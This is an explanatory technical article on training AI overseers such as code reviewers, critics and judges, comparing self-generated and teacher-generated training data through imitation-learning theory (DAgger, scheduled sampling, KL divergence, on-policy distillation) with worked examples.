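# Training AI Overseers on Their Own Outputs or on a Stronger Teacher's

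## What is decided when an overseer is trained on its own or a teacher's outputs?

An AI overseer is a model, or a role that a model plays, that criticises, scores or tests the outputs of an AI system. The system it examines is the overseen model, and a single model can play both roles under different instructions. Developers build overseers mainly because people cannot read everything that AI systems now produce. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, grew 200% in a year and that review became a bottleneck. Anthropic now runs AI review on nearly every proposed code change. In a survey of engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review their own code, as Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. A vendor of AI code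 review sponsored that survey, so the figure may be too high. However, Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI review and keeping up more easily with the volume of changes.

An AI overseer's usefulness as a reviewer depends partly on what it learned from. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training adjusts the model on examples of text. An overseer's examples can come from the overseer itself or from a teacher, usually a stronger model. When there is a teacher, the overseer is called the student and is trained to match the teacher's text or token probabilities.

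### What overseers do

A user asks a code-writing model for a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside the directory /safedir. The model writes a function that checks whether the file's path starts with /safedir. The function looks right but is unsafe, because a path into a directory called /safedir_old also passes the check. The example is slightly adapted from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), in which OpenAI's CriticGPT model pointed out the flaw and suggested a more robust check.

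CriticGPT is a critic, meaning that it reads a question and an answer and writes out what is wrong with the answer. A judge instead gives a verdict, score or preference, often after some written reasoning. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) separated the two jobs in an early set of experiments, with one task for writing criticisms and another for saying only whether the answer had flaws. A reward model is a judge that outputs a number, which developers then use to train another model. If the path check earns 0.1 and a sound version earns 0.9, training moves the code writer toward sound versions, provided the scores are right.

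An overseer can also write its own tests. It makes up an input, here perhaps a request for /safedir_old/notes.txt, and checks whether the function handles it correctly. The same approach works for behaviour that no program can check. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which a model reads a description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, invents scenarios likely to bring it out, plays the user in each, and passes the transcripts to a judge model that scores them from 1 to 10.

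A code reviewer is a good running example because a well-documented one is in daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding system. The reviewer is the same underlying model as the code writer, given a different task, and it can open the whole repository and run code. OpenAI did not simply use the reward model from training as the reviewer. A reward model should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms, and it can draw on extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to guess what the programmer intended, and people stop reading its reviews if they are wrong too often. The two therefore need different training targets.

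### Three choices inside one question

Choosing whether to train a reviewer on its own outputs or a teacher's involves three decisions that developers can make separately: who writes the code the reviewer examines in training, who writes the review, and who supplies the target. The target is whatever tells the reviewer what it should have written or concluded.

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to advise larger coding agents. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, wrote critiques of the agents' work, and the small critic learned to reproduce them. In the second, the small critic wrote ten critiques of its own at each checkpoint in an agent's work, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the best and the worst as a pair for it to learn from. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore determined the training target in both stages, although it wrote the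 critiques only in the first.

A model described as "self-critiquing" may not have been trained on its own critiques. Saunders and colleagues trained their self-critiquing models to criticise model-written answers, but the target critiques were written by people. McAleese and colleagues did nearly the reverse. Human contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code, the critic wrote the critiques, and the contractors rated them. A reward model based on those ratings then provided the training target.

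Six methods recur in this field. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) introduced scheduled sampling, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) trained a student on a teacher's complete answers, and *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) had the student write the answers and the teacher grade them. None of these four methods was designed for overseers, so in their rows the column on examined material lists the input the student receives.

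| Method | Who writes the material to be examined | Who writes the student's own text or actions | Who supplies the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sampling | A fixed dataset, such as photographs to caption | The reference text and the student, mixed token by token, with the student's share growing | The reference text |
| DAgger | The environment, such as a driving game, as the student's actions change it | Mostly the student, usually after a first round by an expert | The expert, who gives an action for each situation the student reached |
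| Training on teacher text | A fixed set of inputs | The teacher | The same teacher text |
| On-policy distillation | A fixed set of inputs | The student | The teacher's probabilities for each next token |
| Self-generated critiques | Usually another model, or the critic in its answering role | The critic | People, a judge or a test that rates the critiques |
| Model-written evaluations | The overseen model, responding to the evaluator's scenarios | The evaluator, which writes scenarios and scores | Often nobody: developers prompt the evaluator without training it, and check its scores against human labels |

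On-policy distillation differs from training on teacher text in two ways: the student writes the text, and the target is a full set of probabilities rather than a finished text. If on-policy distillation does better, either difference could be the reason. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) criticize much of the published evidence for a similar reason, since it varies the source of the text together with the objective, the kind of feedback and other settings.

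### Input shift and prefix shift

A reviewer can meet unfamiliar material in two places: in the code it receives, and in its own half-written review.

Input shift is a difference between the answers an overseer saw in training and the answers it must examine in use. For example, a reviewer trained on code from weak models may have to review code from strong ones, which make fewer and different mistakes. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tests this case. Its code verifiers, which are judges, learned to pick the one fully correct program from lists of two to five, all written by models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. One test set has the same format and spread of quality, but its programs come from models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

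Something like input shift may also affect the Codex reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on problems that people had confirmed, and it found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster when it was allowed less reasoning. They take this as a possible sign of a shift, and their caution seems right, because the problems in the two kinds of code may differ in difficulty and the test set leaves out any bug that nobody had found.

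Prefix shift is a difference between the partial texts an overseer continued in training and those it writes itself in use. Many papers, including *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), call it exposure bias. If the reviewer learned only from a teacher's reviews, each new token in training followed text the teacher had written, whereas in use it follows the reviewer's own text. If the reviewer makes a mistake in its opening sentences, the training examples may not show how to continue from there, so one mistake can lead to others.

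In *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a judge called Sentinel decides whether a code-review comment is technically correct. One comment called an import of the package react-router unused. The judge searched the version of the repository from before the change, found no such import, and was about to reject the comment as being about code that did not exist. A teacher model with access to the gold label (the verdict that human experts had settled on) suggested opening the proposed change, which adds the import, and that suggestion became the training target. A teacher that opened the change at the start would have produced a tidier investigation, but one that didn't show how to recover from searching the old version.

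Fixing one shift does not fix the other. A reviewer trained on its own reviews of last year's code writer has almost no prefix shift but may have a lot of input shift. A reviewer trained on a teacher's reviews of the exact code it will meet has the opposite problem. The two shifts can also make each other worse. Gandhi and colleagues' critic comments every five or ten steps while the coding agent is still working, and the agent reads the comments, so bad early advice changes the work the critic has to examine later.

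### On-policy and off-policy data

A rollout is one complete output sampled from a model. On-policy data are rollouts sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data are text from any other source, whether a teacher, a human or an earlier version of the same model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses an equally strict definition. A student's text becomes off-policy as training continues, even if a teacher scores it again, because the updated student might no longer write it.

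The distinction between on-policy and off-policy data matters for labels like "trained on its own critiques". In *Steer, Don't Solve*, the ten critiques per checkpoint came from the critic as it was before the second stage of training. They were on-policy when that stage began but, strictly speaking, off-policy after the first update. They were still far closer to the critic's usual output than anything Claude Opus 4.6 would write, so in practice the distinction is one of degree.

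An overseer's training is on-policy when the overseer writes the reviews it learns from, regardless of who wrote the code. For example, a reviewer that learns from its own reviews of human code is learning on-policy. If it copies a teacher's reviews, it is learning off-policy, even when the reviewer wrote the code, as could happen if the same model writes and reviews code.

### Measuring the distance to a teacher

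When a teacher's probabilities serve as the target, training needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from them. The usual one is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. Write P(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to a possible next token v, and Q(v) for the student's. Then, summing over all tokens:

- forward KL = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )
- reverse KL = Σ Q(v) · ln( Q(v) / P(v) )

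Suppose a review so far reads "This path check is", and the next word can only be "safe" or "unsafe". The teacher assigns each word a probability of 0.5, while the student assigns 0.9 to "safe" and 0.1 to "unsafe".

- forward KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51
- reverse KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 ≈ 0.37

Forward KL penalizes the student for giving low probability to outputs the teacher considers likely. If the teacher's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" are (0.5, 0.5) and the student's are (0.99, 0.01), forward KL is about 1.61, and it grows without limit as the student's probability of "unsafe" approaches zero. Reverse KL is only 0.64 for the same pair and never rises above about 0.69 as the student moves further. It mainly penalizes the student for putting probability where the teacher puts almost none. If the teacher is at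 (0.01, 0.99), nearly certain that the check is unsafe, and the student is at (0.5, 0.5), reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64.

The difference matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher whose probabilities form two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Under forward KL, the student spreads out to cover both peaks and puts a good deal of probability between them, where the teacher puts little. Under reverse KL, it fits one peak and misses the other. A reviewer trained with forward KL might raise vague complaints that no good reviewer would make, while one trained with reverse KL might keep reporting only one of the two kinds of bug its teacher reports.

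The source of the training text and the direction of KL are separate decisions, though they are easy to confuse because forward KL is conventionally used with teacher-written text and reverse KL with student-written text. Piskorz and colleagues point out that the source determines which prefixes come up in training, while the direction determines how to compare the student and teacher at each prefix. Developers who have the teacher's full probabilities can combine either source with either direction.

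### Relevance against quality

Training a reviewer on its own reviews corrects the mistakes it makes in use, because those reviews contain its usual hunches, habits and dead ends. But the reviews are only as good as the reviewer. If it never notices the /safedir_old problem, it can write ten reviews that all miss it, and choosing the best of the ten will not teach it about the flaw. A stronger teacher is more likely to name the flaw, but its review may rely on steps that the student would not take or could not carry out. The student then learns to continue reviews that it will never start itself.

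Letting the student write and the teacher correct seems to combine the advantages of both, and several methods in the table attempt it. However, the student has to keep generating new text throughout training, whereas teacher text can be reused. The teacher's corrections may also be worse than its reputation suggests. Song and Zheng note that even a capable teacher can mislead when it has to continue from a student's mistaken beginning. Experiments so far do not consistently favour either source of text. Piskorz and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from student-written text on the tasks they trained for, while Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that on-policy training mattered less as their code verifiers grew larger.

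## Why does it matter whose outputs a model learns from?

How much prefix shift harms a reviewer depends on how long its reviews are, how much damage one mistake does, and whether the reviewer can copy its teacher at all. Most of the theory comes from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn a task by copying an expert. Its early examples were driving and video games, but code review has the same form. At each step, the student sees a situation and picks an action, which affects the next situation. For a reviewer, the situation is the code plus the review so far, and the action is the next token.

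### Learning from the expert's examples alone

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Developers record an expert at work and train the student to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Write π for the student's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π* for the expert's, and T for the number of steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the total cost that π can expect over all T steps. Suppose the student disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert reaches. Ross and colleagues start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in 2010:

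J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The two factors of T come from different sources. The student has T chances to depart from the expert, each with average probability ε, so the probability that it departs at all is at most Tε. After a departure, it may be in a situation that no training example covers, and ε doesn't limit how badly it does there. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at each of up to T remaining steps. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

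The square is not just a loose estimate. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts the next symbol of a sequence and has an error rate of ε when it sees the correct previous symbol. When it has to read its own output instead, its expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

A string of identical bits gives exactly this formula. The right rule is to copy the previous bit, and the model fails to do so with probability ε. Let p_t be the probability that bit t is wrong. That happens if the previous bit was right and the model slips, or if the previous bit was wrong and the model copies it faithfully:

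p_t = (1 − p_{t−1})·ε + p_{t−1}·(1 − ε) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p_{t−1}

Starting from p_0 = 0, this gives p_t = (1 − (1−2ε)^t)/2, and adding up p_1 to p_T gives the formula. With ε = 0.01 the numbers are:

| Length T | Mistakes if errors did not compound (Tε) | Mistakes when the model reads its own output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 |

At first the number of mistakes grows roughly as T²ε/2. The growth slows later because even random guessing gets only half the bits wrong. The model is equally skilled in all three rows, and in each it would score 99% on a test that always supplied the correct previous bit.

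### Asking the expert about the student's own situations

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects training examples in the situations that the student itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first student learns from the recording.
2. The student performs the task, with the expert taking over at random steps if the developers wish.
3. The expert states what it would have done in every situation that came up.
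4. A new student learns from these answers together with the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the developers keep the student that does best on held-out data.

Ross and colleagues prove a different bound for a student whose error rate ε refers to its own situations:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with a run handled entirely by the expert and replaces the expert with the student one step at a time. When the student takes over step t, it already handles the earlier steps, and the expert still handles the later ones. The cost changes only if the student picks a different action from the expert at step t, and then it rises by at most u. Averaged over the steps, this happens with probability ε, so replacing the expert at all T steps adds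 at most uTε to the total cost.

The bound now depends on u. If a racing kart drifts toward the edge of the track, a good driver can steer it back within moments, so u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If the kart drops off the track and the race is over, u can be close to T, and the bound is no better than T²ε. Later papers call this property recoverability. It applies to reviewers too. Suppose that a review of the /safedir function opens by calling the path check safe. The mistake does little harm if a good reviewer could take over at that point, try the path /safedir_old/notes.txt and withdraw the remark. But if the required format puts a final verdict in the first word, it is too late to correct the mistake.

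DAgger does not guarantee that ε will be small. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one student satisfies the bound with an extra constant and with ε_N in place of ε. ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the student could achieve over all the situations collected. If no available policy can copy the expert in all of them, ε_N stays high however many rounds there are.

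The experiments show that an expert's examples can lack the recoveries a student needs to learn. In Super Tux Kart, a linear controller learned from a human player to steer around a track from which the kart could fall, using a shrunken image of the screen. When the controller trained only on the human's own laps, more laps did not improve it, because they were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds of about one lap each, and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some way off, so a student trained only on its play got stuck when it stood right against one. DAgger students learned to get free. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, they travelled an average of 2,980 units if the student had played alone in training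 after the first round, and 3,030 if the expert's share of the moves had halved every round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional moves freed Mario when he was stuck, which made the training data more varied.

The effect was smaller in a third experiment, on reading handwritten words letter by letter. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and to 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess does less harm here than in a game because it doesn't change the next letter's image.

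### Scheduled sampling and its wrong targets

DAgger needs an expert who will answer questions about any situation, but developers of text models often have only a fixed set of reference texts. Bengio and colleagues designed scheduled sampling to get a similar benefit from those texts. At each position in a reference sentence, the model's next prediction follows the reference token with probability q, and otherwise follows a token that the model has just produced. q starts near 1 and falls during training along a straight line, an exponential curve or an S-shaped curve. The target is always the reference token.

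On image captioning, scheduled sampling raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6, and it was part of the system that came first in the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. On parsing, where the model writes out the grammatical structure of a sentence, it raised the F1 score from 86.54 to 88.08. A captioning model that always continued from its own tokens, from the start of training, had a BLEU-4 score of only 11.2. One that sometimes received random words in place of its own scored 29.2, so some of the improvement seems to come from any disturbance of the prefix, but most of it from disturbances that resemble the model's own errors.

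The weakness of scheduled sampling is that its target stays the same even when the model writes something different. Suppose a reference review reads "This check is unsafe because a path into /safedir_old also passes", and the model writes "safe" instead of "unsafe". Scheduled sampling still uses the rest of the reference sentence as the target, so it trains the model to write that the check is safe because a path into /safedir_old also passes.

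Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved that more data does not remove this problem. He considered sequences of two symbols, x₁ and x₂, with true distribution P and model distribution Q. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

KL(P(x₁) ‖ Q(x₁)) + q · E_{z∼P}[ KL(P(x₂|z) ‖ Q(x₂|z)) ] + (1−q) · E_{z∼Q}[ KL(P(x₂) ‖ Q(x₂|z)) ]

where z is the first symbol that the model sees when it predicts x₂, and E is an average over z. The term with weight q covers the cases in which z is the real first symbol, so the model learns how x₂ depends on it. The term with weight 1 − q covers the cases in which the model supplied z. The target is then the second symbol of a reference sequence whose first symbol the model never saw, and its best response is to predict how common each second symbol is overall. As q approaches 0, the optimum becomes P(x₁)·P(x₂), which treats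 the two symbols as unrelated. Statisticians call such a method inconsistent, because it can miss the truth even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent it.

A two-symbol example shows the failure. Let x₁ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let x₂ always equal x₁, so that only the pairs 00 and 11 occur. Suppose the model always supplies the first symbol during training. Whichever symbol it supplies, the reference pair is equally likely to be 00 or 11, so the target for the second symbol is 0 half the time. The model then does best by ignoring the first symbol, which produces 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so half of all pairs are wrong. If the first symbol instead comes from the reference pair with a fixed probability q, the optimum gets (1 − q)/2 of pairs wrong, or a quarter at q = 0.5. With ordinary training on the reference pairs, the model would learn the rule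 perfectly.

Both methods let the student write the prefix, but DAgger avoids this problem because the expert provides a new label that fits that prefix. If the student writes 1 where the reference had 0, the expert labels what should follow a 1, which is 1.

Huszár guessed that scheduled sampling did well on captions because training had stopped before the model reached the faulty optimum. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) accepted the criticism but argued that the gains in robustness still pointed to a real problem with ordinary training. They also gave some direct evidence of prefix shift. After 500 steps of free running, the internal states of a speech synthesis network occupied a different region from its states when it was fed reference data. They then trained a second network to tell the two kinds of run apart, and trained the generator to make them indistinguishable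 to that network. This brought the regions closer together, but the benefit for text was small. Prediction on character-level text improved from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, with training taking three times as long, and there was no difference on word-level text.

### When copying the teacher does not compound

The T²ε bound looks like bad news for any language model trained only to predict the next token of somebody else's text, yet such models can write long and coherent passages. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the bad news depends on assumptions that often do not hold. They analysed behaviour cloning with the log loss, which adds up log(1/π(a)) over the expert's actions a. This is the usual loss for language models. They assumed that the student can represent the expert exactly, that the expert always acts the same way in the same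 situation, and that the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R. If J now stands for expected reward, then after n recorded runs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the student could have learned. The length T does not appear. The standard earlier analysis has RT where this one has R. Under the earlier analysis, reviews ten times as long would need ten times as many examples for the same guarantee, whereas here the number stays the same, as long as the set of possible policies does not have to grow.

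The proof works by counting whole runs, where a run fails if the student departs from the expert anywhere in it. The student and the expert pass through the same situations until the first departure, so the probability of failure is the same whether one follows the expert's runs or the student's. Later steps do not change the count, and a failed run loses at most R.

This is consistent with the copying example. A model that gets 1% of bits wrong will make at least one mistake in 63% of 100-bit runs (1 − 0.99^100). The T²ε bound describes how badly such a model will do, while Foster and colleagues calculate how many examples a model needs to avoid having that error rate. A model that can represent the rule "copy the previous bit" should learn it from a handful of strings and stop making mistakes.

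They also prove that, without further assumptions about the student, no online method, including DAgger, can improve on this guarantee for every problem. But the result suits students that use the same parameters at every step, as transformers (the networks behind language models) do. The guaranteed error also shrinks more slowly, with 1/√n instead of 1/n, if the expert's choices are partly random, as a language model's usually are.

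Asking the expert also helps a great deal in some special cases. In one of the paper's constructions, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but recovering from a wrong first action is simple. A student that learns only from recordings has to learn the complicated pattern, while one that can ask about its own situations can learn the recovery instead. A small reviewer might benefit in the same way if its teacher opens reviews with elaborate reasoning that the reviewer can't reproduce but doesn't need for finding the bug.

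The answer also depends on whether one counts complete runs, as Foster and colleagues do, or individual labels, as *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) does. Counting labels makes more sense if an expert charges for each answer. The paper describes a variant of DAgger that queries the expert about one situation at a time, and proves that it needs fewer labels than behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

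The experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly agree with their theory. They trained students on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with runs of 50 to 500 steps, and adjusted the rewards so that longer runs were not worth more. For a given number of expert runs, the students' shortfall hardly depended on length. It did grow with length when a small GPT-2 model learned to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert, and a proxy for complexity based on the network's weights grew as well. Their explanation is plausible, but the proxy is rough.

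### When the student cannot match the teacher

The assumption that the student can represent the expert is weakest when developers train a small, cheap overseer on a large model's text, which is also when they most want to use a teacher. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why a student falls short. Training may not find the best policy available, there may be too few examples, or no available policy may match the expert. More data or computation can't fix the third problem, called misspecification. The student will have to make some mistakes, and it needs to act in the environment to find out which ones are serious. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to get halfway.

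Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, analyzed how misspecification affects next-token training. They measure the distance between distributions over whole texts by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for ones that never overlap. Even if the best available student is within distance d of the teacher, log loss can select one whose distance is around T·d, where T is the number of tokens in each text, though this growth levels off as the distance approaches its maximum.

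A made-up comparison shows how this can happen. Two candidate students write reviews of 500 tokens:

- Student A matches the teacher perfectly on 99.9% of programs. On the remaining 0.1% it is hopeless, with a log loss 2 units above the teacher's at every token. Its average excess loss per review is 0.001 × 500 × 2 = 1.
- Student B gives slightly wrong odds at every token of every review, with an excess loss of 0.0015 each time. Its average excess per review is 500 × 0.0015 = 0.75.

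B has the lower log loss. However, A's squared distance from the teacher is at most 0.002, while B's is about 0.34 if the small errors are independent of each other. A's log loss is higher because every token of its rare disasters adds to the loss, even after the review is already ruined.

Changing the loss or training on text from the student may not solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that chooses the student by adding up separate losses for each token can be off by a factor that grows in proportion to T, no matter how much data it has. The proof also covers some online methods, including forward training, a predecessor of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step on the situations that the earlier policies reach. A method that compares candidates on whole texts can keep the factor constant, but the computation is impractical. Under a standard cryptographic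 assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant in general, even for a simple family of linear models.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee but leaves open how much the barrier affects ordinary students. Its proof uses students with separate parameters for every step, whereas transformers share parameters across steps. In the proof's example, the best student's distance from the teacher is only 2^−T. At T = 100 that is less than 10^−30, and a hundred times as much is still negligible.

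*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) identifies a further problem with methods that train on the student's own runs. Both DAgger and on-policy distillation compare candidate students on situations that earlier students reached. Suppose the current student is a reviewer that often digresses at length about code style. A candidate that never starts such digressions, but would handle them terribly, gets a high loss on the current student's text, so training may keep the worse reviewer. The paper's correction gives less weight to any prefix that the candidate would rarely write. If the candidate is a tenth as likely to write a prefix as the current student, the loss there counts a tenth as much. The paper also caps the total loss a single run can contribute.

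With these corrections, Liu and colleagues get the best possible guarantee for reverse KL from student-written text, up to constant factors. They get the same guarantee from teacher-written text with just the cap. Both results require the teacher's full probabilities at every step. The result for teacher-written text is surprising because reverse KL averages over the student's text and so seems to call for student-written data. If the teacher provides only the probability of the token that was actually written, student-written text can need far more examples than teacher-written text. A low probability for the student's token doesn't show which token would have been better, whereas teacher-written text at least shows which tokens the teacher tends to choose. These guarantees are for idealised algorithms, and Liu and colleagues leave practical versions and tests to later work.

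Some experiments support the idea that misspecification is the main cause of compounding errors. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the length of tasks from 50 to 450 steps in settings where the student could not observe everything that mattered. The shortfall of cloned students depended strongly on task length, while that of DAgger students depended on it less. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on length in similar tasks when the student could match the expert, which suggests that errors compound because of misspecification rather than a shortage of examples. The same concern applies to overseers whenever their teacher has information they lack, as in *CRJudgeBench*, where the teacher had the gold label.

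### When the teacher makes slips

A teacher's text can also be worse than the teacher's best judgement. Language models usually sample tokens at random from their probabilities, so a teacher occasionally writes a token to which it gave low probability. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this as noise that replaces a clean expert's action with probability η at every step. The goal is for the student to do as well as the clean expert after seeing only the noisy one.

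In this model, the number of examples needed to learn from recordings grows exponentially with length in the worst case, by a factor of (1 − η)^−(T+2). At η = 0.01, that factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000 steps. It grows so fast because few long recordings are clean from start to finish. With 1,000 steps, only about one in 23,000 is clean, and the rest mostly show how the expert carries on after a slip. An online student can write a clean prefix itself and ask the expert for the next action, and the answer is right 99% of the time however long the prefix is. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of examples then grows only polynomially with length in general, and not at all if the clean expert has one fixed action per situation and the noise is limited and spread over many alternatives.

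They tested this on a small model that adds 31 numbers and reports the remainder after division by 7, writing out each intermediate result. With a clean teacher, the model learned fastest through behaviour cloning. They then corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with probability 0.2 until the first error, and every token after it. The model now learned nothing from behaviour cloning, or from standard on-policy distillation even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. It reached perfect accuracy with a variant of on-policy distillation in which the student always writes its most likely token instead of sampling one. This is probably because sampled prefixes contain errors, after which this teacher gives only noise. If so, student-written text is useful only while the teacher can still respond sensibly to it.

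The results on school mathematics problems are harder to interpret. Every online method beat behaviour cloning, even with a teacher that was sampled in the ordinary way and solved 59.89% of the test problems. But the student had about a quarter as many parameters as the teacher, so misspecification may explain this result just as well as noise does.

### Scores, verdicts and long reviews

The first thing to check about an overseer is how much of its own text it has to read. A judge that outputs a single score has T = 1, so T²ε, Tε and ε are equal. It never continues from its own words, so it has no prefix shift. It can still have input shift, which is the usual problem with reward models.

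A judge that reasons for thousands of tokens before its verdict may be more prone to exposure bias. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that this bias was pronounced in models trained on a teacher's long reasoning. Their outputs often differed from the training text, such as in length, and could reach unexpected states that led to wrong answers.

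The bounds show roughly how much the choice matters. Suppose a judge writes 5,000 tokens and departs from its teacher at 0.01% of them, and only the final verdict counts, so the loss for a whole run is at most 1. If that error rate holds on the teacher's prefixes, the judge may depart somewhere in up to 5,000 × 0.0001 = 50% of runs, and the bound allows every departure to spoil the verdict. If the same rate holds on the judge's own prefixes, and a departure changes the verdict at most one time in 50 when the teacher takes over straight afterwards, then u = 0.02 and the extra error is at most 0.02 × 50% = 1%. Real judges will usually do better than the 50%, since many departures only change the wording. The risk is greater for a critic, because people read all of its comments. Mistakes can add to the loss throughout the review, and in that case T²ε applies in full.

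Some reviewers also open files and run code, so a bad step changes what they read next as well as what they have written. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger for a similar setting. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applied it to software agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with the teacher and the student each taking some of the steps in a run. These agents did consistently better than agents trained on teacher text, agents trained with on-policy distillation, and agents trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

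*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that DAgger assumes the expert is right and that each step can be judged when it happens, and that neither assumption holds for such agents. For example, it may not be clear whether a reviewer should have opened a particular file until a test fails ten steps later. In the method the paper proposes, the teacher corrects only the first error in a student's run, and the student then continues by itself. The method also filters out corrections in which the teacher was wrong.

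## How can a stronger teacher score the student's own outputs?

A language model can serve as the expert in DAgger because it gives a probability to every next token of a text, whether or not it wrote the preceding tokens. On-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities to score each token of the student's own rollouts.

### The algorithm

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student receives an input, such as a program to review, and samples a rollout. The training software records the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
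2. The teacher reads the same input and rollout, and computes the probability that it would have given to each of those tokens. It writes nothing itself.
3. The software subtracts one log probability from the other. The result is the token's advantage, a number for how strongly training should encourage that token.
4. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The next step starts with new rollouts from the updated student.

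Write y_t for the token at position t, π_T(y_t) for the teacher's probability of it and π_θ(y_t) for the student's, both given the input and the rollout so far. Then

A_t = log π_T(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the advantage is ln(0.06/0.6) ≈ −2.30, and the student becomes less likely to write that token there. If the student gave another token 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the advantage is ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ +0.92, and the token becomes more likely. When both models give a token the same probability, the advantage is zero.

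For a rollout of |y| tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/|y|) · Σ A_t · log π_θ(y_t)

with each A_t held fixed during the update. Minimising it reduces the reverse KL at every position the student reached. In the earlier example of a review that reads "This path check is", the student gave 0.9 to "safe" and 0.1 to "unsafe", and the teacher gave 0.5 to each. "Safe" has an advantage of −0.59 and "unsafe" has +1.61. Their average, weighted by how often the student writes each word, is −0.37, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed. The gradients match as well. Differentiating Σ Q · ln(Q/P) gives Σ ln(Q/P) · ∇Q plus Σ ∇Q, and the second sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. Since ∇Q = Q · ∇ln Q, the first sum is the average of −A · ∇ln Q over the student's own tokens.

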